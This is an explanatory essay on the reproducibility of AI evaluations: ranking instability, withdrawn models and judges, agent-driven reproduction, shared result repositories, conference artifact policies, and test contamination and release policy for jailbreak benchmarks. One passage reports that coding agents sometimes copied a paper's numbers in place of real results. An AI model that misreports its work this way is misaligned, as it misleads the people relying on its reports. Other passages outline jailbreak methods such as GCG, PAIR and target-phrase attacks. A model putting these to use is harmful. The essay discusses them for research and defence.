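Even with one fixed program, a ranking can depend on which prompts are in the test. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, checked this on one of Sarkar's own evaluations. Eight models listed the rules and conditions in each prompt several times. The score was the overlap between two lists by the same model, calculated as the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries across both lists. For example, a list of a, b and c and a list of b, c and d have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5. The models' averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, and Sarkar ranked them in a table.

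To test the ranking in the table, Sarkar repeatedly drew prompts at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again. Over about 9,600 usable draws, the last model stayed last 99% of the time and the second-to-last kept its place 86% of the time. The top two held their places in 68% of draws, and the four in the middle in only 27% to 48%. One reason the top places are uncertain is that the first-placed model had completed just three prompts, while the runner-up had completed 22. The test is strict, since a model that swaps places with its neighbour counts as having moved, but it shows that the data are enough to identify the worst model and not the best.

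The table also depended on how Sarkar chose which result to keep for models measured more than once on the same prompt, a rule that nobody would normally report. Keeping the run with the larger time budget rather than the earliest run changed the figures for four of the eight models. It also raised the share of cases in which a model returned exactly the same entries every time from 20% to 28%.

A third problem was in the software. An earlier version of the study had reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu could not be reached. These models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and Sarkar's program probably timed out after 60 seconds and recorded a failed connection. Sarkar withdrew the finding, although the exact cause is still uncertain.

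Of the seven claims and assumptions in the audit, only the claim about which model was least consistent kept strong support. This is one small study of an unusual task, so it can't show how often published rankings would fail the same checks. Most of the checks needed few resources, though, because Sarkar had saved the raw outputs.

### When a hosted model changes or disappears

Sarkar's last check was to call the models again. The original measurements date from 30 May to 11 June 2026. By 17 August, four of the eight models in the table were unavailable because their hosting company had withdrawn them on 15 July, so nobody can now repeat the study as Sarkar described it. Counting models that Sarkar had tried but left out of the table, ten of 15 had disappeared.

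All eight were open models, so people with enough hardware can probably still run them, but the test would not be quite the same. The software that serves a model can change its score, as the empty Pythia answers in the HELM rerun show, and Sarkar could not verify that the company had been running the weights it named. When a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer run it at all. Sarkar cites Johnson and Obradovich, who could no longer submit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003.

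If a provider updates a model but keeps its name, a rerun still returns a score, whereas a rerun on a withdrawn model produces an error message. Outsiders may therefore not realise that they have tested a different model. Such an update probably explains the drop in JailbreakBench's GPT-3.5 result.

When a language model rates the answers in an evaluation, that model can also become unavailable. *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tried to reproduce three benchmarks for chatbots that offer emotional support, all of which use language models as judges. For MentalBench, GPT-4o was still available as the judge, and where the tested model was also unchanged, the new scores were almost identical to the old ones. For MentalChat16K, the original judges were no longer available, so *CARE-MH* gave the same answers to newer models from the same companies, replacing GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 and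 Gemini Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer judges gave lower scores on nearly every measure, with the largest drops for qualities such as empathy and active listening and smaller ones for safety.

The answers in that comparison had not changed, so the drop came entirely from the change of judge. Someone who scored a new chatbot with the new judge and compared the result with the old published scores would conclude that the chatbot was worse than its predecessors, even if it was just as good.

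### How much AI agents can now rerun

Getting old code to work mostly means finding compatible library versions, reading error messages and trying again. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and act on the results, now do much of this work.

The clearest success is CORE-Bench, which asks agents to rerun the released code of scientific papers and report the results. In December 2025 the team that runs its leaderboard declared the benchmark solved, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Batzner and colleagues list Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at 42.2% on the hard version with the team's own agent software and at 77.8% with Claude Code. The team also corrected a few grading errors by hand, according to the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*. But CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code was already known to work, so it is a much easier test than rerunning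 a random collection of old defences.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) selected papers differently, taking 100 from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and choosing one central result from each. An agent succeeded if it obtained that number, within a set tolerance, from an experiment it had run itself with limited computing time. The table gives the best result by any of four agents.

| What the original researchers released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
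|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

The success rate falls with each missing part, which supports releasing checkpoints as well as code. Even with everything available, the best agent failed on most papers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so a shortage of computing time was seldom the reason. The most common mistake was implementing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Some attempts may also have failed because nobody could reproduce the published results.

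These rates probably understate what agents can do now. The team tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, but no agent based on Claude, GPT or Gemini. Each model had one attempt per paper and used the same basic software, and the CORE-Bench result shows how much agents can gain from better software.

Agents also differ in how readily they repair a broken set-up. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code fixed compatibility problems without being told to. OpenAI's Codex did not do so consistently and averaged 47.2% accuracy with the same prompt, so the researchers added guidance on fixing such problems. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), which tests only whether agents can build a working environment, found that most failures came from missing packages and incompatible versions, much the same problems that stopped Carlini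 and colleagues.

Better documentation helps coding agents as well as people. *ReproBridge* (2026) compares original releases with improved ones on 1,029 tasks from 36 machine learning papers. The improved releases raised the success rates of four coding agents by 5.5 to 23.2 percentage points and cut the cost of running them by about a fifth.

Current agents could probably run a good share of the 165 image defences that people could not get working in a few hours, especially where the only obstacle was an old library. Defences without a checkpoint or training instructions would be harder, because the agent would have to train a new model and guess the missing settings. A low robust accuracy might then result from those guesses rather than from the defence.

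### Checking whole conferences

Cheap coding agents make it possible to rerun far more papers than people could check by hand. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, by Hugging Face's Abubakar Abid, describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used these agents to try to reproduce 2,226 papers from the 2026 ICML conference. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, which is a low bar because the event examined about 16 claims per paper on average. Only 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced.

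For 23% of the papers, at least one claim was judged false or remained contested. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so at least one team in each case must have made a mistake or tested something different. The organisers withdrew one finding that a paper was wrong because the rerun had compared running times in different units.

Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, reduced such misunderstandings by asking researchers to state in advance what their code should reproduce. At a smaller conference, STAI-X 2026, an agent checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers, succeeding on 48 and failing on 85. In 68 of the failures, however, it found no reason to request changes, since data may be private, for example, or an experiment may take too long for a conference to repeat. Three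 of the successful checks still revealed something that needed an explanation or a repair.

Human reviewers approved 20 requests to the researchers, who supplied corrected code, extra material or clarifications. The reviewers closed all 20 requests, though in some cases nobody had confirmed the full result. The failure rate at this conference was 64% if failure means that the agent could not reproduce a result, or 15% if it means that a result needed action from the researchers.

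An agent's report of success needs checking too. Dong and colleagues mention a test in which agents that had access to a paper sometimes copied its numbers when missing files made reproduction impossible. An agent can also make this error unintentionally, by running a script that prints a table from saved results without running the experiment. Salunkhe and colleagues guarded against this by having a separate model trace every reported number to the run that produced it, and they gave a score of zero to any agent that copied its number from the paper.

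## Who maintains shared testbeds and records of results

A shared testbed needs someone to check new leaderboard entries, keep old code running as libraries change, and record the settings behind each score. Batzner and colleagues argue that such infrastructure is a public good, because everyone involved in evaluation needs it but nobody gains enough from it to build it alone.

Suppose a shared testbed takes 40 weeks to build and would save each of 50 research groups two weeks of work. The testbed is worth building because the groups would save 100 weeks in total. But a group that builds it alone spends 40 weeks to save two, and it would save the same two weeks if another group built it. If every group considers only its own time, none will build the testbed.

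### What builders gain

The example leaves out what builders gain besides the time they save. A small team of academics built RobustBench and got a well-known paper out of it. In the *WOOT '26 Call for Artifacts*, for a conference on attack techniques, the computing association USENIX tells researchers that sharing their code leads to recognition and higher-impact papers. If such a paper is worth 40 weeks of work to one group, that group will build the testbed even though the other 49 use it for free.

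Citations reward maintaining a testbed less than releasing it. A team publishes the main paper once, but each new entry on RobustBench takes hours of computing, and repairing a broken library rarely leads to another paper. People who contribute to someone else's site gain even less, which may be why RobustML received so few outside evaluations.

A company that pays to maintain a shared record of results can stop doing so. Papers with Code was a free website that collected machine learning results. According to Coursera, it held more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards before it shut down in July 2025. Niels Rogge of Hugging Face, who is trying to revive it, says that nobody maintained the site after Meta acquired it. The old data are still public under an open licence. Rogge uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards, and checks the results himself. Agents may reduce the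 work enough for one person to maintain such a record, though it would then depend on that person.

These cases suggest that the public-good argument explains poor maintenance better than it explains whether anyone builds a testbed. Its premise that everyone needs shared infrastructure is also too strong, because a company whose model looks best under its own settings may prefer not to have its results shown next to anyone else's.

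### What other researchers reuse

*AdversariaLLM* states that earlier jailbreak toolboxes have seen limited use, and cites as examples four attacks whose developers wrote their own code. At least two of these attacks, GCG and PAIR, date from 2023, before HarmBench and JailbreakBench existed, so they are weak evidence that researchers avoid the frameworks now available. A count of how many recent attack papers use those frameworks would be more informative.

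Researchers reuse parts of these frameworks. The AdversariaLLM toolbox includes the harmful requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, along with judges from several earlier projects. Its developers expected judging to be especially easy to share, so they made their package of judges work without the rest of the toolbox. The package warns users when their settings differ from those in the paper that introduced the judge.

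*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extends RobustBench's design to neural networks that classify rows of a table, such as loan applications, network traffic or hospital records. Its testbed, TabularBench, has a leaderboard, a model zoo, one standard attack that combines two methods, and a "dataset zoo" of five real datasets enlarged with synthetic rows.

Simonetto and colleagues could not reuse an attack made for images unchanged, because the columns of a table depend on one another. On a loan application, for example, the monthly payment has to match the amount and length of the loan. The lender's software would reject an application that broke this rule, so the model would never receive it. An attack that ignores such rules wastes attempts on impossible inputs and makes models look more robust than they are. The TabularBench attack therefore follows gradients while penalising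 broken rules, and also runs a genetic search, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising candidate inputs.

A separate robustness test was useful. On a dataset of phishing web addresses, five network designs with standard training had ordinary accuracies between 92.5% and 94.4%, but their accuracies under attack ranged from 8.9% to 58.0%.

RobustBench collected models from other researchers, whereas Simonetto and colleagues trained more than 200 models for TabularBench themselves. TabularBench is therefore good evidence that RobustBench's design also works for tabular data, but not that other groups will contribute to it.

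People seem to reuse resources that they can connect to their own work with little rewriting. RobustBench and EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness need only a model, a judge needs only a request and an answer, and a set of harmful requests is just a file. A shared attack framework is less convenient because researchers with a new attack have to restructure their code to fit another group's. This explanation is based on a handful of cases, and familiarity may matter as much, since reviewers often expect results on benchmarks they know.

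### What one record in Every Eval Ever holds

Every Eval Ever, which Batzner and colleagues described in June 2026, stores results from other people's evaluations in one format. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, the project began with a workshop at NeurIPS 2024, and its leaders include researchers at IBM, Hugging Face and the Technical University of Munich. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the format, and about 110 commented more informally.

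Suppose a student tests an open model on a set of reading questions with HELM. A converter reads HELM's log files and produces a record, which is a text file that both people and programs can read. Its contents fall into five blocks:

| Block | What it holds | The student's record |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, and whether it comes from a run or from a published document | A run by the student, who did not develop the model |
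| Model | The model's name, and the service or software that ran it | An open model on the student's own computer |
| Settings | How the model generated its answers | Temperature 0, at most 20 tokens per answer |
| Results | Each score, its metric and any margin of error | 62% accuracy, where higher is better |
| Per-item outputs (optional) | A separate file with each prompt, answer and score | All 1,000 questions and answers |

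The record shows whether a higher or lower score is better on each metric, because the number alone can be ambiguous. For example, a score of 0.31 is good if it measures toxicity but poor if it measures the share of programming problems solved.

Results may not be comparable even when they share a metric name. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues list a perplexity of 5.47 for Llama-2-7B from one program and 8.79 from another. One program averages the model's errors over tokens and the other over words, so a reader who saw only "perplexity" might conclude that the model had got worse.

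The student uploads the finished record to Hugging Face. A program checks that the required fields are present and correctly formatted, then one of the project's maintainers reviews the record and adds it to the repository.

### Incomplete records

Few of the fields are required. If the temperature is unknown, the record omits it rather than listing a default value. Batzner and colleagues chose this rule because a stricter one would have excluded many existing results.

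The repository has grown quickly under this rule, to about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, converted from 31 formats. The model count is probably somewhat too high, because a list of the most frequently tested models includes "Human" and has Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice, with and without hyphens. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. So far, the collection depends more on extracting results from papers than on evaluators submitting their own.

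The service that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown for more than 98% of results. If each of the 31 formats counts equally, the service appears in 27% of records on average and the temperature in 23%. IBM Research's article gives a 2% figure for the service next to "less than 25%" for temperature. These figures look very different but aren't comparable, because the first weights every result equally and the second weights every format equally.

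These gaps limit how much money the repository can save. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in it would cost between about $4,000 and $370,000, and they consider the lower figure unrealistic. The estimate assumes 1,000 short questions per evaluation and leaves out the cost of agents and reasoning models, so the true cost could be much higher. But a stored score saves money only when it can replace a new run, and someone who needs results at a particular temperature cannot use a record that doesn't state the temperature used.

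The repository is also currently of limited use for robustness research. None of its 25 most common benchmarks is a jailbreak test. The format has a place for details about a judge, but an attack's settings and budget would apparently have to go in a miscellaneous field.

### Conflicting results and changes

Every Eval Ever keeps conflicting results side by side, such as LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores from HELM and the Evaluation Harness. Each score has its own identifier and the name of the program that produced it, so readers can see a likely reason for the difference. The validation software issues a warning if a record doesn't name the program and flags probable duplicates, but it accepts the record in both cases.

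Nobody may overwrite an accepted record, because earlier analyses may depend on it. A contributor corrects a mistake by adding a new record, and the old one then links to it. Maintainers mark a faulty record as retracted and give the reason, but do not delete it.

Batzner and colleagues also describe how they would handle a dispute. If a company complained that a leaderboard had tested its agent with outdated software, the maintainers would keep the leaderboard's result, mark it as disputed, and invite the company to submit a new result. They would not decide which result was right. This spares them from judging every dispute, but leaves the decision to readers, who may know less about the evaluation. Nobody had disputed a record when they described the procedure, so it was still untested.

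Maintainers approve routine additions themselves. For a major change to the format, the community discusses a proposal, and the maintainers then try to reach a consensus. If they can't, they decide by majority and record the objections. Contributors can become maintainers after several contributions if the community accepts them. Major contributors can also become co-authors of the paper on a release, and the first such paper has 48 authors. Co-authorship gives contributors some personal benefit from work that others share, but it rewards new releases more than everyday upkeep.

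### Evaluation Cards

A repository can hold a large number of results without making it easy to see which ones deserve trust. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models. They also merged different names for the same model, which Every Eval Ever leaves to its users. Their software computes four signals:

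| Signal | What it checks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether a few basic settings, such as temperature and maximum answer length, are present | Ignores random seeds and hardware |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results have an entry | Measures documentation, not quality |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries | Relies on what reporters say about themselves |
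| Comparability | Whether scores from different set-ups or organisations differ by more than 5% | Ignores chance variation |

The software shows readers what is missing but does not grade anyone. Policymakers can choose a plain-language summary, and researchers can see the individual settings.

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 101,843 results (101,955 in the body of the paper) for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for, equivalent to three of 28 fields.

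Developers documented their tests even less thoroughly than outsiders documented theirs. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both groups had reported, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none. This fits the public-good argument, since recording the settings takes developers time and mostly helps other people.

Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to public reporting rather than to their software. This is only partly convincing, because a program that copies a score from a leaderboard may miss a temperature reported elsewhere, such as in an appendix. The 96.5% is therefore best read as the share of database entries that are incomplete. A missing temperature also doesn't always prevent a rerun, since some multiple-choice tests compare the model's probabilities without generating an answer.

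Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from more than one party. Among these roughly 900 pairs, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold. The rate was much higher (94 of 181, or 52%) among groups of results where several organisations reported the same metric. Some of these differences could be due to chance. On GPQA Diamond, a 198-question science test, five percentage points is only about ten questions.

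### What conferences require and reward

Conferences can change researchers' incentives because they decide which papers to publish. For 2026, NeurIPS renamed its datasets and benchmarks track "Evaluations & Datasets" and made evaluation a subject of study. Reproductions, audits and negative results are eligible, and a submission does not have to outperform earlier work. Someone who finds a serious flaw in an old testbed can therefore publish the finding at a leading conference, though routine repairs are still unlikely to be enough for a paper.

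The NeurIPS track requires code at submission if a paper's main contribution is something others will run, such as a benchmark suite or software tool. It encourages but does not require code for a purely analytical paper. Reviewers must be able to get the data and code without asking the researchers personally, or the organisers can reject the paper without review. NeurIPS does not treat data and code as supplementary material, so both were due in final form with the paper on 6 May.

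Anyone submitting a dataset must describe it in Croissant, a standard format that programs can read. According to *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026), reviewers will see a warning if the "responsible AI" fields are missing.

Security conferences call the code, data and other material behind a paper its "artifacts". At USENIX Security 2026, researchers had to make artifacts available during review or explain why they couldn't. After provisional acceptance, a committee checks that the promised files are public, and USENIX rejects the paper if researchers withhold them without a good reason. The files must be on a permanent archive such as Zenodo. GitHub does not qualify, although NeurIPS accepts it for code. Researchers can restrict access to sensitive files but must release the rest.

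USENIX leaves further checks optional. Researchers can ask the committee to confirm that an artifact works or that it reproduces the paper's main results, and the best artifacts receive awards. IEEE S&P, another leading security conference, also gives awards but makes the whole review optional. At MLSys, a conference on machine learning systems, a separate committee awards badges to artifacts that are available, that work, or that reproduce the paper's results.

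### Whether the rules produce usable releases

The new NeurIPS rules are too recent to assess, so the best evidence comes from security research. USENIX Security's *Artifact Evaluation* explains that the conference made sharing the default in 2025. A page of statistics titled *USENIX Security* lists how many artifacts passed each check before and after the change:

| Year | Sharing | Available | Working | Results reproduced |
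|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Voluntary | 138 | 119 | 96 |
| 2024 | Voluntary | 142 | 126 | 99 |
| 2025 | Required, with exceptions | 394 | 204 | 150 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of available artifacts nearly tripled, while the number that reproduced their paper's results rose by about half. The share of available artifacts with reproduced results therefore fell from 70% to 38%. The further checks were optional and many teams may not have asked for them, so the lower share doesn't mean quality declined. The increase in available artifacts may also be partly due to how they were counted, because before 2025 researchers could publish code without submitting it for review, and the table would not include that code.

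*Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* (Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by searching for artifact links in the papers themselves, close to 9,000 of them from four leading security conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily but did not consistently increase when conferences changed their policies, although the changes did coincide with a move to more stable hosting. *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research* (2020) also found steadily more links and available artifacts between 2014 and 2018. When sharing is already rising, almost any new rule can look effective if one compares only the years before and after it.

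Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, studied machine learning security, the field closest to robustness testbeds. Across nearly 750 papers from 2013 to 2022, they found no statistically significant difference in artifact availability before and after conferences introduced committees to review artifacts. Artifacts that had passed review worked more often than those that had not. This may be partly because researchers with well-organised code are probably more willing to submit it.

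Recent security research artifacts are easy to download but harder to run. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) tried to retrieve 1,916 artifacts from papers published between 2023 and 2025, and only 24 attempts failed. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried 97 artifacts that conference reviewers had already used to reproduce the papers' results. Twelve were missing or incomplete, and 23 needed hardware or software that many researchers don't have. The team got 43 of the remaining 62 running within an hour each, using web searches and AI tools but no help from the original researchers.

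Ballon reports in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* that only 23 of the 97 artifacts needed less than ten minutes of active work. Three that had worked during the conference's review no longer worked four months later. A badge is therefore good evidence that an artifact once worked, but it does not make anyone responsible for maintaining it.

In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) conclude that artifact review has improved availability and quality but has not yet increased reuse. They propose that other researchers maintain and extend an artifact after publication, while an archive preserves the original version. Each new version would link to the original and credit the people who worked on it. Credit would give maintainers some reward, though it might not be enough to motivate the dull but necessary work of updating libraries.

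## Whether testbeds should be fully public

A testbed may stop working as a test once it is fully public, because researchers may tune their models to it and its items may end up in training data. People who want researchers to publish everything assume that it will still work. Someone may also use released attack material to cause harm.

### Tuning to a public test set

Researchers can tune to a public test set without cheating. Suppose a team builds ten versions of a network, scores each on the test set and publishes the best score. If the versions are equally good, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the published score will be about 3 points too high on average.

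ImageNet should have been an extreme case of tuning to a public test set, because researchers had used the same test photographs for years to choose between designs. In 2019 Recht and colleagues checked for this by collecting ImageNetV2, a new test set, with a procedure as close as possible to the original one. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, probably just because the new photographs were slightly harder for networks. If tuning had been the cause, the networks that had benefited most from it would have dropped furthest and the ranking would have changed. But the ranking stayed nearly the same, and the more accurate networks tended to lose fewer points. The near-perfect line that Taori and colleagues fitted through their standard models also suggests that tuning was not the cause.

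Salaudeen and Hardt went further in 2024 with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as they could manage. They trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The accuracies differed from those on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order. Beyer and colleagues cite this work as a reason to think that a field can progress with flawed tests. However, the result is evidence about designs rather than particular checkpoints, because every network was newly trained before the comparison.

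Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, are less confident about rankings. They took the scores of more than 55 models on the eight language tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark and recalculated the averages for every possible selection of tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and there were almost 60 different orders for the top three places. A method may therefore look superior partly because it happens to suit the tasks that a field has settled on.

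The two findings are compatible because Salaudeen and Hardt changed the images but kept the task, whereas Dehghani and colleagues changed the tasks. Many of the SuperGLUE models were also variants of one design, so small differences could easily reorder them, while the ImageNet designs span years of progress. Dehghani and colleagues' finding does not support keeping testbeds secret, because the same model would have won if SuperGLUE's organisers had hidden every question but kept the same eight tasks.

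Rankings that combine many tasks can depend on which other models are entered. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place over three tasks. Model A finishes first and model B second on two tasks, and B beats A on the third, so A leads. Then two weak models join. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks, but between B and A on the third. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, while B's are still 2, 2 and 1, so B leads although neither model has changed. ImageNet did not have this problem because it had only one task.

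Developers can also choose which results the public sees. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Anyone who tests many variants and publishes only the best gets a score raised partly by luck, as the team with ten networks did. Hiding the questions would not remove this advantage, because visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own. Publishing more results, by requiring every tested variant to appear on the leaderboard, would work better.

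### When the opponent adapts

Results about accuracy carry over reasonably well to natural shifts such as ImageNetV2, where nobody chooses the images in response to the model. They do not carry over to attacks, as the RobustBench components that helped only under AutoAttack showed. Attacks can also be tuned to defences, as may have happened with two popular public ones.

Language models provide another example. Many attacks look for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with a set phrase, which the benchmark supplies along with each request. Mazeika and colleagues trained their attack-resistant model, R2D2, against one such attack, GCG. Beyer and colleagues found that R2D2 holds up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the benchmark's phrases but remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request and the phrase matters much less. R2D2 seems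 to have learned partly to avoid those phrases, which is a narrower skill than refusing harmful requests.

Secrecy probably would not fix this. Hidden photographs would not expose a defence that blocks only a weak attack, because the test would run the same attack on them. A hidden attack program would stop designers from tuning against it, but it would also stop other people from checking the scores, and real attackers can use any method they like. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner asked for a new attack on each finished defence. Outsiders can build one only if they have the defence, so releasing the models is especially important for adversarial robustness.

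### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on much of the web, so a test posted online may well become training data. A model trained on the test then looks more capable than it is, or safer than it is if the test measures resistance to jailbreaks. Overestimating safety is the worse mistake for anyone deciding whether to release the model.

For images, the effect of having test data in the training set seems small, judging by OpenAI's search for near-duplicates in CLIP's training data. Jailbreak tests may be more sensitive, because a model can pass them just by recognising a familiar kind of request and refusing it. Beyer and colleagues argue that a model trained on the prompts and target phrases of one dataset will appear more robust on that dataset and on similar ones.

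The experiment they offer in support did not involve training any model. They took existing models and one harmless request, for a blog post about a software library. They then measured how improbable each model found an answer beginning "Sure, here's a blog post", in the style of HarmBench's target phrases. Their measure was the average loss over the $T$ tokens of the phrase:

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t$$

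Here $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to token $t$ given the request and the earlier tokens. For a single token, a loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 7 to about 0.1%.

The phrase was not equally natural for all models. Their losses differed, and several models with extra safety training had extremely high losses. Beyer and colleagues think this is probably because the safety training used datasets with answers in this format. The request was harmless, so caution about its subject cannot explain the result. It would be harder for an attack to make such a model produce the phrase, even if the model would readily give a harmful answer that started differently.

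This is suggestive evidence from one prompt. It shows that some safety-trained models avoid a phrase that a public benchmark uses, but it doesn't show how many points this adds to their scores or whether the benchmark's data was the source. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the benchmark's phrases and one with different phrases, and then attack both copies with each set.

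For tests of ability, researchers can reduce the problem by training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them, so that all have had equal practice. This wouldn't work well for jailbreak tests, because the extra training could change the refusals the test is supposed to measure.

Providers can also deliberately patch their models against published prompts, as OpenAI probably did after the release of JailbreakBench's prompts. Such a patch is good for users, but a low success rate for the old prompts is then weak evidence of how the same models would handle a new attack.

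### Misuse of released attacks

Builders of jailbreak benchmarks have made different decisions about release. Some early researchers withheld their prompts for fear of misuse. Chao and colleagues published theirs to support reproducibility, while MLCommons limited access to authorised reviewers.

Withholding material such as attack prompts makes sense if it works on models that people use, if someone with bad intentions couldn't easily get something as good elsewhere, and if the likely harm outweighs the benefit to research. A provider can patch a hosted model so that the prompts stop working, but it can't patch copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. However, anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so the prompts add little to what they can already do.

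Old attacks on weakly defended models are also easy to replace, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeating a request is sometimes enough. A method that broke a well-defended model, such as either of the two that withstood FAR.AI's July 2026 test, would be scarce and therefore more valuable to a criminal. The argument for withholding attacks gets stronger as defences improve, so a policy that was reasonable in 2024 may not be reasonable now.

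Harm also depends on which parts of a testbed researchers release. A harmful request usually contains no dangerous knowledge. An attack prompt helps someone get an answer, and the answer may contain usable instructions, especially if it comes from a capable model. But other researchers need the answers to check a judge's verdicts. Publishing the requests and verdicts while restricting access to the most dangerous answers would preserve much of a testbed's value. Counts of real crimes committed with a benchmark's prompts would be better evidence than these considerations, but such cases are hard to trace.

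### What the remedies cost

Beyer and colleagues want every dataset to come with fixed, separate parts for training and evaluation, so that researchers don't train on test prompts by accident. This is the easiest remedy, and it keeps everything public. But it depends on people keeping the parts separate, and a program that collects web pages will collect both. Stronger measures restrict what outsiders can rerun.

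| Remedy | Main benefit | Cost in reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training and evaluation parts | Prevents accidental training on the test | None |
| Hidden test set | Keeps items out of training data | Only the organisers can rerun the test |
| New items on a schedule | Limits how long a leak matters | Scores from different rounds are harder to compare |
| Gated access | Keeps dangerous material from the general public | Only approved people can rerun the test |

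OpenAI's paper on its o1 model illustrates the problem with hidden data. It claimed that o1 both complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than existing models. On StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests, an automated judge marked about 274 of o1's responses as correct and about 247 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, a highly significant difference ($p\approx0.004$). But OpenAI had also asked people to check the verdicts, and by their count the rates were 92% for o1 and 90% for Claude. Beyer and colleagues calculated that this difference could easily be chance ($p\approx0.38$). The result for harmless requests was also inconclusive, as described earlier. The claim therefore depends on tests with OpenAI's internal datasets, which outsiders can't rerun.

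Hidden items are also hard to keep secret from the companies whose models they test. To evaluate a hosted model, the organisers must send the questions to the provider's servers and then rely on the provider not to keep them.

Under renewal, organisers assume that items will leak and replace them before the leaks matter much. Beyer and colleagues suggest introducing a new evaluation set at regular intervals, for example every quarter. If the organisers publish each set when they retire it, others can rerun old results after a short delay. A lasting drawback is that a model tested in spring and one tested in summer answer different prompts, so they can't be compared prompt by prompt, and an equally precise comparison needs more prompts. The new set might also be easier or harder than the old one, which more prompts would not correct.

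Organisers can avoid both problems by running the old models on every new set, provided those models are still available. Half of the hosted models in Sarkar's table no longer are, so renewal works best for models with downloadable weights.

With gated access, approved researchers can rerun everything, including the attacks. But someone has to decide who qualifies, and an organisation that controls access to its own benchmark could turn away its critics, so an independent committee would be safer. Gating suits dangerous answers and working attacks on current models, which relatively few researchers need. It would be excessive for ordinary photographs, since the evidence from ImageNetV2 suggests that years of public use did little damage.

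### Models that outsiders cannot run

All of these remedies work only if someone outside the company can at least query the model. Outsiders cannot run anything on models that a company keeps to itself. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that named evaluators would work inside their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company did not publish more because some information about safety could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gave what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

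According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees use company equipment and have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, while the other three are closer to outside auditors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI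 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details.

| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December |
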